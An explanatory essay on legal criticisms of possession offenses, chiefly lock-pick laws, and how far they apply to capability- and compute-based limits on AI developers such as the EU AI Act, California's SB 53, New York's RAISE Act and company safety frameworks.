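# Criticisms of possession offenses, and whether they apply to capability-based limits on AI

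## Possession offenses and the meaning of overcriminalization and overbreadth

A possession offense is the crime of having a prohibited thing under one's control, whether or not one ever uses it. Common examples involve drugs, guns, stolen goods and burglars' tools. These offenses let police step in before the thing is used. *Policing Possession* (Dubber, 2001) reported that New York law contained at least 153 possession offenses, and that one in every five prison or jail sentences in the state in 1998 was for one of them. Legal scholars have long criticized possession offenses. Some of their criticisms may apply to capability-based limits on AI, which are rules triggered by what a model can do, because these limits also apply before anyone has done harm with the model.

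Lock-picks, thin metal tools that turn a lock without its key, illustrate most of the difficulties with possession offenses. The same tool may belong to a locksmith who lets people back into their homes, a hobbyist who opens padlocks for fun (sport picking), or a burglar. A flat ban covers all three, so a legislature that wants to reach only the burglar has to write something about the holder into the offense, such as a trade, a purpose or a criminal record.

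### What the law counts as possession

Possession in law means control, which is different from owning a thing or holding it. Justice Elena Kagan (2015), writing for the Supreme Court in *Henderson v. United States*, gave the standard American definitions. A person has *actual possession* of a thing when they have direct physical control over it, and *constructive possession* when they lack physical custody but still have the power and intent to control it. The burglar with a pick in his pocket has actual possession of it. If he leaves it with his brother, who will return it or use it as told, he has constructive possession.

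*Henderson* shows the limits of what counts as control. Tony Henderson, a Border Patrol agent, surrendered his guns to the FBI after prosecutors charged him with distributing marijuana. He pleaded guilty to a felony, and federal law forbids felons to possess firearms. He then asked the FBI to transfer the guns to a friend who had agreed to buy them. The government refused, arguing that choosing who received the guns was itself a way of controlling them. The Court disagreed because Henderson still owned the guns, and the statute does not take away a felon's ownership or right to sell. It would bar the transfer only if he could afterwards use the guns or direct someone else's use of them.

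Japanese police use much the same idea. Oita Prefectural Police's *特殊開錠用具の所持の禁止等に関する法律等の趣旨、要点及び運用上の留意事項について* (2025), a circular that instructs officers on Japan's lock-pick law, defines possession as factual control, so a person possesses a pick that they keep in a cupboard at home or have given to someone else to keep. *Carrying* is narrower and requires having the pick ready for immediate use.

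Control alone is not enough, since people can control things they know nothing about. Section 2.01(4) of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, counts possession as an act only if the person knowingly obtained or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it. Someone who buys a second-hand coat with a lock-pick in the lining does not meet that test until she finds the pick and has had time to get rid of it. New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018), a model jury instruction, also excludes control that is "fleeting or uncertain in its nature."

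Section 2.01(4) also fills a gap in the code by declaring possession to be an act. The code requires a voluntary act or a failure to act for guilt, and it defines an act as a bodily movement. Having something is neither a bodily movement nor a failure to act, as Hawaii's drafters concede in the official commentary to their state's version of the rule, *Voluntary act includes possession*, in the Hawaii Revised Statutes. Critics doubt that declaring possession to be an act settles whether it is one.

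Knowing that an object is there also differs from knowing what it is. Hawaii's rule on possession requires knowledge only of the physical object, and the state treats knowledge of its qualities as a separate question of fault. In a 2000 firearms case, a Hawaii court held that recklessness about whether the object was a gun was enough. New Jersey makes that knowledge part of possession, so its courts tell jurors that a possessor must know what the item is. A man who keeps a lock-pick believing it is a dentist's tool therefore possesses it under Hawaii's rule but not New Jersey's.

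### Three types of offense

*Simple possession* requires no proof that the holder planned any harm. Japan's lock-pick law, for example, forbids anyone without a business or other legitimate reason to possess tools made specially for opening locks. The penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The Japan Times' *Crackdown eyed on lock pickers* (2003) reported that the cabinet had approved the bill, which the government hoped would reduce burglaries. Oita Prefectural Police justify the law by saying that ordinary people don't need such tools, and that outside business they are used to break into buildings.

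The hobbyist is a counterexample to that rationale. The circular's list of holders with a plainly legitimate reason includes locksmiths, lock manufacturers testing their products and the court officers who enforce judgments, but not hobbyists. The list is not exhaustive, and police officers are to weigh a person's job, circumstances and motive together, so the hobbyist's position depends on whether the officer, and later perhaps a court, accepts the hobby as a good reason. Japanese legislators wrote a narrower rule for screwdrivers and crowbars because so many people own them. It bans only the concealed carrying of certain types without good reason.

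*Possession with intent* also requires a plan to do something harmful. Under the Code of Virginia's *Possession of burglarious tools, etc*, a person commits a felony by possessing tools "with intent to commit burglary, robbery or larceny." On its face, this does not cover hobbyists who have no such intent. Most American states that legislate on burglars' tools take this approach, according to *Lockpicking Laws in the United States*, a survey by TOOOL, an organization of lock-picking enthusiasts, though some of the survey's entries date from 2006.

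The intent requirement can be weaker than it looks. Virginia also treats possession by anyone "other than a licensed dealer" as prima facie evidence of criminal intent, so a jury may infer the intent from the possession unless something rebuts it. TOOOL's lawyers could find no definition of a licensed dealer. The survey quotes a Virginia ruling that, once possession is shown, the accused must offer a reasonable explanation, though the ultimate burden of proof stays with the prosecution. The Nevada Revised Statutes contain a similar inference and exempt only a mechanic or tradesman in an established shop "open to public view." On that wording, a locksmith carrying picks to a customer's house would not be exempt.

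The third type is *possession barred to a class of persons*. The standard American example is the federal gun ban in *Henderson*, under which a felon commits a crime by possessing a rifle that a neighbor could lawfully own. Oklahoma has a similar offense for burglary tools. It applies only to people with a previous burglary conviction who possess three or more tools from a short list of sledgehammers, pry bars, punches, chisels and bolt cutters. It also requires intent, so it combines two types in one offense. Lock-picks are not on the list, so even a convicted burglar could own one without violating this statute.

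Legislatures like possession offenses because these offenses let police act before a burglary or shooting, and because possession is easier to prove than intent. The Japanese law served both purposes. An older statute on minor offenses already covered concealed break-in tools, but Oita Prefectural Police explain that its penalties were too light to deter and that it restricted arrests.

### Overcriminalization

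Criticism of possession offenses is part of a wider complaint that modern states have too much criminal law. In *Six Questions About Overcriminalization*, Husak (2023) notes that the United States had 183 federal crimes in 1873 and by some counts has more than 4,500 now, but argues that such totals are little help in judging this complaint, since some of the growth may be justified. For Husak, a state overcriminalizes when it goes beyond the principles that justify using criminal law at all. Anyone who makes the accusation therefore needs a theory of what the criminal law is for, since a person who would abolish punishment will see overcriminalization in every offense and a totalitarian will see it in none.

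Husak takes criminal law to be the law that exposes people to state punishment, and punishment to be a deprivation that the state deliberately imposes in order to stigmatize. A fine can count as punishment, a tax does not, and deportation and forfeiture of property are disputed cases. A rule can therefore be burdensome, or even foolish, without being an instance of overcriminalization. The kinds of law Husak considers suspect include those that punish creating a risk and "ancillary" offenses, which forbid one thing in order to reduce something else associated with it. His examples of ancillary offenses include weapons possession and going equipped for a burglary.

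Brown, in *Rethinking Overcriminalization*, is skeptical of the complaint. Brown argues that the baseline should be what the public wants, and that by this standard the problem in the American states is modest, because legislatures reject many proposed crimes and repeal old ones, and prosecutors ignore most of the silly statutes that critics like to cite. The point about prosecutors does not help much with possession, since Dubber's New York figures describe offenses that the state enforced in large numbers. The choice of baseline matters more. If most Japanese voters approve of the lock-pick ban, then on Brown's test the ban does not overcriminalize. Husak could still say that it does, if it punishes hobbyists who deserve no punishment. Husak's definition fits objections to possession offenses better, because they are mostly claims about what individuals deserve, and a popular law can treat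 a minority unjustly.

### Two meanings of overbreadth

Lawyers use "overbreadth" in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the wide sense, a statute is overbroad when it covers too much conduct. Brown applies the word to statutes that criminalize conduct most people consider innocent or trivial, and argues that such laws take away liberty for no good reason and give police and prosecutors extra grounds for arrest and conviction. A lock-pick ban that covers hobbyists is overbroad in this sense. Calling a statute overbroad in this way is a criticism and has no automatic legal effect.

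In its narrow sense, overbreadth is a ground for striking down a statute under American free-speech law. Ordinarily, a defendant cannot escape conviction by arguing that the statute would be unjust to somebody else. In speech cases, however, a court can invalidate a statute that forbids a substantial amount of constitutionally protected speech relative to what it may properly forbid, even if the defendant challenging it engaged in unprotected speech. Judges allow this because people who fear a sweeping law may stay silent rather than test it in court.

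New Jersey's statute on burglars' tools, reproduced in TOOOL's survey, shows the difference. Besides possession, it punishes publishing plans or instructions for making or using such tools, if the publisher intends someone to use them for crime. Without that intent requirement, the offense would cover a hobbyist's guide to practicing on a padlock. A burglar on trial for publishing plans could then cite such guides and ask the court to strike down the provision. The same argument would fail against a charge of possessing a pick, since keeping a tool is not normally speech.

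### The objections

Critics of possession offenses press four main objections, and each looks different depending on who holds the pick.

The *status* objection is that a possession offense punishes a condition instead of an act. Someone who inherits a box of tools, notices a pick in it and leaves it in the attic has committed no identifiable act but still possesses the pick under the *Model Penal Code* rule.

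The *innocent-holder* objection concerns people who mean no harm, like the hobbyist, or who do not know what they have, like the man who thought he had a dentist's tool.

Critics concerned about *official discretion* object that when many harmless people break a rule, police and prosecutors decide which of them to punish. Dubber regards possession as the successor to vagrancy, the charge American police once used to arrest people they considered undesirable.

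The fourth objection is the *burden on lawful use*, and it applies even if nobody is prosecuted. According to TOOOL, anyone who sells a lock-pick in California must record the buyer's name, address, date of birth and identification number and keep the record for a year. A rule like that is a small burden for a locksmith, but it may lead a hobbyist to give up.

A more general objection, separate from these four, is that no harm has yet been done when the police find the pick. The possible burglary is what scholars call a remote harm, because it happens only if somebody makes a further choice. Husak leaves open how far from the finished harm criminal liability may begin. An offense that requires proof of intent applies closer to the harm, because the prosecution has to show that the holder has already formed a plan. A person can commit a simple possession offense without any plan, which is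 why some theorists accept offenses that require proof of intent but reject most simple possession offenses.

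## Limits on AI developers that depend on what a model can do

Some capability-based limits depend directly on tests of a model, and others on how much computing a developer used to train it (training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior). These limits can apply when a developer trains a model, keeps it on its own machines, lets customers use it over the internet, or publishes the weights so that anyone can run a copy. Only a rule about keeping the model is much like a ban on owning lock-picks. A rule about training is closer to a ban on making them, and a rule about release is closer to a limit on selling them.

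So the comparison depends on whom each rule binds, what triggers it, what it forbids or requires, and what the penalty is.

### The European Union's systemic-risk category

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and puts extra duties on providers of those "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official web edition, with amendments up to 27 July 2026), a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says the category covers the most advanced models of the day and others with an equivalent impact. Its examples of systemic risk include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of autonomous models.

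A police officer can recognize a lock-pick by looking at it, but nobody can recognize a model's capabilities that way. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as additions). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below this threshold.

Providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will meet it, and under the European Commission's *Article 52* they can send arguments against the classification with the notice. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines let providers use a model's capabilities to show that it presents no systemic risk.

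Like Virginia's rule on burglars' tools, the European rule relies on a fact that is easy to establish to presume the one that matters. It presumes a model's capabilities from the computing used, and the provider has to rebut the presumption. The European rule is harsher in one way, because the provider has to persuade the Commission, while Virginia's prosecutors keep the ultimate burden of proof. But its consequences are milder, since a provider who loses takes on regulatory duties, while a defendant who loses in Virginia is convicted of a felony.

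Article 55 of the Act lists those duties. The provider must test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The category does not make it unlawful for a provider that performs the duties to have or sell a model with systemic risk.

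The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Article 2(8) excludes such models from the Act as a whole. On this wording, a university that trains a very large model and never markets it has no obligations under these provisions. The exemption helps commercial laboratories less, because a company that plans to sell its model must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

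### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

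Most of the duties in SB 53 concern disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists published governance frameworks, transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents, and whistleblower protections. The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new frontier model.

Two provisions of California's statute apply to unreleased models. The statute defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing or using a model, as well as from deploying it. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. These developers must therefore give the state some information even about frontier models they keep to themselves. This is the closest California comes to regulating possession, but keeping such a model is not an offense.

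The Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties of up to $1 million (BillTrack50). Large developers can incur these penalties by failing to follow the frameworks they publish, so the state can enforce commitments that the companies wrote themselves.

New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with the governor, legislators dropped this ban in favor of publication duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

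### What companies have promised

Sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), and companies have since published their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how these work. A company names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. It then tests its models for those capabilities and uses the results in its decisions about development and release. For biological weapons, testers might have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much access raises their success rate.

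Company frameworks are the purest capability-based limits, because a test of the model itself triggers them. They are also the weakest in law, because the company writes the rule, applies it and can rewrite it, and faces no legal penalty for breaking it except under California's enforcement provision. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's and California's rules also leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined.

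A newer proposal would limit training itself. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Until then, a laboratory that kept its promise would not have a model above the limit, even for its own use. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded the following month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code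 and solve science problems.

### Bills and proposed bans

US federal law has no equivalent of SB 53. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

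Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported that the House received a bill on 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer. The act would also displace state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

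Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own that, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), would let the government block a model's release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the court to weigh the harm of allowing the release. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and Hashim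 concludes that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the wording on state laws.

Critics of possession offenses should like parts of this design, whether or not it is good safety policy. A court would examine one model and one alleged danger, and the government would bear the burden of proof. A hobbyist with a lock-pick gets much less protection under the Japanese statute.

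Proposals for outright prohibition go further. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three organizations launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, explain that the international debate on such red lines is mostly about capabilities, and that the red lines would require developers to show, before a model reaches the market, that it lacks a specified dangerous capability. Such a rule would combine a ban with a reverse burden, and the developer would have to prove a negative. Governments have not reached such an agreement, and the deadline is weeks away.

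Criminal penalties are rarer still. In 2024, a report commissioned by the US State Department from the company Gladstone AI suggested that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. It also urged the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

| Rule and status | Whom it binds | Trigger | What it requires or forbids | Sanction |
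|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk category (in force) | Providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Administrative fines; possible recall |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks and release reports; report incidents | Civil penalty of up to $1 million |
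| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Training compute and revenue, as in California | Publish safety frameworks; report incidents within 72 hours | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Company frameworks (voluntary) | The company that wrote the framework | Tests for capabilities named in advance | Add safeguards, or hold back development or release | None, except through SB 53 |
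| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced as of October 2026) | Frontier developers | More than 10²⁵ operations; for blocking, an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Submit to outside evaluation; obey any order against release | Court order blocking the model |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (proposal) | Governments, and developers through them | Specified dangerous capabilities and uses | Forbid them | Left to a future agreement |

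None of the six rules makes it an offense merely to have a model, and all six regulate release in some way. Those already in force let a developer release almost any model if it meets testing, publication and reporting requirements. Some duties begin before release, such as European notification and Californian reports on internal use, but a company breaches them by failing to report rather than by having the model, and it knows what it has built. The clearest true possession offense in this field is a British one covering AI models made to produce child abuse images.

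### Why training compute is a rough stand-in

Lawmakers use compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute is also a single number, whereas experts disagree about how far to trust tests of what a model can do. More compute has generally meant a more capable model.

Training compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. A lock-pick law on the same pattern would regulate tools by the hours spent making them. It would work tolerably while all toolmakers were equally skilled, but it would begin to fail when one of them learned to make good picks quickly. Suppose that developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same ability. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 6 × 10²⁴ four years later, which is below both the Californian and the European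 thresholds.

Something like this has already happened. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the LessWrong forum, quotes Anthropic's remark that in many cases the models used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include the later stages of training. California also counts those stages, so the figures can fairly be compared with SB 53's threshold.

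On these figures, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic does not have to publish the state's transparency report when it releases them. The company could still be covered by the statute, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more computation. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a model can use fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still be well above it. It is not clear from the statement how many Claude models exceed the European threshold.

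Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute trigger of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic is therefore arguing for a rule that would burden it, which gives some reason to believe its figures. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have little other evidence, and regulators depend on the companies' own numbers.

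Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem of covering too many developers. The investor David Sacks complained in October that Anthropic's draft bill, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is an overbreadth complaint in the wide sense. As training a large model becomes cheaper, more startups will cross any fixed threshold, many with models that are ordinary by then. A single number therefore misses dangerous models that were trained efficiently, while covering less efficiently trained models that are not dangerous.

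European legislators anticipated some of these problems. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with benchmarks of capability. The Commission also acknowledges that a model below the line may pose systemic risk through its reach or through *scaffolding*, the software and tools that developers build around a model. The Commission can designate such models, which helps if the line is too high, and providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk if it is too low. California's statute has neither mechanism. A state agency must recommend updates to the statute's definitions every year, beginning by January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to act on them.

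A threshold's errors matter more in a ban than in a reporting duty. A developer wrongly caught by the European presumption has to write some documents and argue with an official. If the same threshold defined a ban, the error would stop legitimate work, and a dangerous model below the threshold would be legal. Some proposed international agreements rely on monitoring the large computing clusters where developers train advanced models, but backslashN warns that unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already.

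### Use and capability in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often governments prohibit AI capabilities. They collected rules on general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, up to 30 July 2026. They excluded the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, as well as all defense and national security rules.

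The researchers sorted prohibitions by what they target. A *capability prohibition* forbids a system that can do a certain thing, however people use it. A *use prohibition* forbids an application, whatever the system can do, and an *outcome prohibition* forbids a harmful result. For locks, these would be a ban on picks, a ban on picking other people's locks, and a ban on entering other people's houses by any method.

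Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (about five). Nineteen of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India, where prohibitions mostly advise what developers or agencies "should" do. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a developer could not tell from the text what level of capability is prohibited.

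Company frameworks concentrate on weapons and other catastrophic risks, but the researchers found only one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking ability. Binding prohibitions tend to be in areas where older law, such as criminal law or online safety regulation, already provided a way to impose them.

The researchers generally counted each section of a law or guideline separately, so a long statute weighs more than a short one, and they included bills that legislators have not passed. The EU supplies 29 of the prohibitions. The ratio of 90 to 24 is best read as a description of how officials draft rules, and is weak evidence of how many developers each rule affects. With only 24 capability prohibitions, new laws in a couple of countries could noticeably change the share that is binding.

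Schwab and colleagues regard the pattern as a weakness. They argue that evaluators can test a capability before release, but officials can enforce a ban on a use or an outcome only after someone has misused a system or suffered harm. A critic of possession offenses would mostly welcome the same figures, because legislatures have so far reserved the force of law for things that people do.

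## Punishing a risk before any harm is done

In 2011, the English criminal law scholar Andrew Ashworth argued that many possession offenses meant to reduce the risk of serious harm, such as bans on guns, are unfair because they punish people for harm that nobody has yet decided to do. Lawmakers who prefer to ban uses rather than capabilities have followed this argument, knowingly or not. Much of his reasoning appears in an Oxford doctoral thesis by Lee, *Criminalising Pre-Inchoate Terrorism-Related Offences*, and in a review essay by Ferzan (2013), *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*.

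### Ashworth's argument

Ashworth takes the law of attempts as the outer limit for punishing uncompleted crimes. The *Model Penal Code* requires a "substantial step" toward a planned crime before it counts an attempt, such as a burglar working a pick into a stranger's lock. Some earlier steps stay lawful even for people who do plan a crime. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), gives the example of someone who orders a disguise for a robbery. A hobbyist who keeps lock picks in a drawer is further from a crime than that person, because he plans none, yet a flat ban on picks makes him a criminal.

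The distance matters because the burglary is a remote harm. It would take a further choice, by the hobbyist or somebody who gets the picks from him, and that choice may never come. In a passage that Ferzan quotes, Ashworth lists the drawbacks of convicting people too early. People have to give up options that are valuable to them and may well be harmless, they lose the chance to change their minds out of remorse or fear, and the police gain considerable power over them. Ashworth is arguing for a narrow law of attempts, which covers people who intend a crime, and his reasons apply more strongly to people who possess something without intending any crime.

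His last premise is the moral one that people should answer for the choices they have made, not for choices that they or others might make later. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, whose 2011 book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* Ferzan reviews, argue that punishing a holder now for what he himself might do treats him like a child who cannot resist temptation. When the feared choice is somebody else's, the holder has to answer for a stranger's decision. Baker, in *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, objects on this ground to laws against passive begging. Supporters of those laws say that visible disorder leads criminals to believe nobody polices the area. Baker replies that it is unfair to punish beggars in order to deter other people's crimes.

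The unfairness grows with the penalty. Lee examines two British terrorism offenses that carry up to 15 years in prison without requiring proof that the defendant intended terrorism. One covers possessing articles in suspicious circumstances, and the other covers information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 the information offense has also covered viewing such material online, even once, although the government's first draft required three viewings. Defendants can plead a reasonable excuse, but Lee thinks a single viewing is still too remote from any terrorist act to deserve punishment.

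Ashworth makes two exceptions. He accepts possession offenses that require proof of a further intent, as Virginia's law on burglars' tools does. A person who has tools and a plan to burgle has already made a wrongful choice. He also accepts offenses of failing to safeguard a dangerous object, such as leaving a loaded gun where a child can reach it. The gun's owner has been careless even if the child never picks it up.

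The safeguarding exception needs its own justification because criminal law does not usually require people to prevent harm. Ashworth looks for a special link between the person and the danger, such as having created it. In a 1983 House of Lords case, a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smoldering, and moved to another room. The court upheld his arson conviction because he had started the fire, though accidentally, and then done nothing about it. Ashworth doubts that knowingly controlling a thing is enough to make people their "fellow citizens' keepers".

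The intent exception is weaker than it looks. Ferzan gives the example of Bob, who buys burglars' tools to break into a victim's home. If punishing Bob for what he might later choose insults him, punishing him once he has a plan should insult him just as much, because he can still drop the plan. Ferzan and Larry Alexander therefore hold that the state should not punish anyone who could still prevent the harm simply by deciding not to cause it. Few legislatures would accept the implication, which Simons points out in *Retributivism Refined*, that a driver who speeds around a blind curve, confident that he can stop in time, would deserve no criminal penalty.

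Ferzan would still let the state stop Bob, much as a person may stop an attacker in self-defense. Bob has formed a plan and begun to act on it, so he cannot fairly complain if others assume he will carry it out. The power to take the tools away is separate from the power to punish Bob for having them, but a possession offense combines the two.

### Husak's tests for crimes of risk

Husak instead looks for risks that the state may punish. If it could punish only actual harm, a failed murderer would go free, but if it could punish any risk of harm, it could criminalize almost anything. His example is dropping out of school, since dropouts may be more likely to commit crimes. Unlike the strictest critics, he accepts that possessing burglars' tools ought to be a crime.

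Douglas Husak's 2008 book *Overcriminalization* sets four tests for crimes of risk. The risk must be substantial, and the law must reduce it. The harm must be one that the state could punish someone for causing on purpose, and the person punished must be to blame for the risk. Husak's 1995 article has an earlier version of the list, with examples of what such tests rule out.

The test about the harm is the easiest to apply. Under it, the state may punish people for risking a harm only if it could punish them for causing that harm deliberately. Nobody should go to prison for deliberately failing to save money, so the state may not punish people for doing things that make them less likely to save. A ban on selling pornographic films could pass the test if it aims to prevent sex crimes, but not if it aims to stop viewers from adopting an obnoxious ideology, since deliberately spreading an ideology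 is not a crime. Husak points out that an offense of simple possession does not name the harm it is meant to prevent, so a critic often has to guess what that harm is.

The prevention test calls for evidence, which legislatures seldom collect. Gardner, in a review of *Overcriminalization*, thinks this is the test criminal laws most often fail, because a ban can drive an activity underground, where it becomes more profitable and harder to supervise. Drug laws are Husak's main example. Green recounts in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?* that a ban can push users toward other drugs or make the banned one more attractive. Even a law that works on average will catch people who were never going to do any harm. Husak would let them show that their conduct had not increased the risk.

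Blame is the hardest question to settle. Husak is sure that selling a gun for profit is wrong if the dealer wants the buyer to use it in a crime. He leaves open whether it is wrong if the dealer merely knows the buyer might do so, or ignores that risk.

The 1995 article adds that the conduct must not be too remote from the harm. A law against getting drunk in a bar would fail this test, because many drinkers take a taxi home instead of driving. The article also suggests, more tentatively, that people who give up the dangerous course should not be liable, such as someone who takes an illegal weapon to hand it to the police.

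A flat ban on lock-picks passes the harm test because burglary is a crime, but it fails the blame test when applied to hobbyists. Whether it reduces burglary is an empirical question.

Critics disagree about how much the tests restrain legislatures. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that Britain's new terrorism and money-laundering offenses satisfy Husak's constraints if they are seen as protecting potential victims who feel vulnerable. If so, his theory may justify much of the growth in criminal law that he set out to limit. Lee uses similar principles to condemn the terrorism possession offenses. Terms like "substantial" and "blame" allow both conclusions, so a legislature that fears a catastrophe will find the tests easier to pass than Husak intended.

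### When a remote harm can fairly be charged to someone

Part of the disagreement arises because writers use "the harm principle" for two different principles, as Duff and Marshall (2015), two philosophers of criminal law, point out. One lets the state use coercion to prevent harm, while the other lets it restrict only conduct that itself causes or risks harm. A lock-pick ban fits the first if it prevents some burglaries, but it fits the second badly because it also covers the hobbyist who has never brought picks near anyone else's door.

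Simester and von Hirsch describe a standard way to decide whether to criminalize conduct. Lawmakers weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, then check that the ban does not violate rights such as privacy or free expression. Simester and von Hirsch object that this method treats liberty as just one more factor to weigh. When the harm depends on someone else's later choice, they also require *imputation*, meaning a reason to treat that person's wrongdoing as partly the defendant's own.

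People can be held responsible for someone else's crime only if they were "normatively involved" in it, for example by urging, advising or assisting it. Causing or predicting the crime is not enough, and neither is doing something that others might copy. Supplying a product counts as involvement if the product's core function is to do harm. A military flamethrower meets this test, but a car doesn't, even though some buyers will use their cars as weapons. In borderline cases, Simester and von Hirsch would require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use. A seller of lock-picks, whose customers include locksmiths, would therefore commit no crime without that intent.

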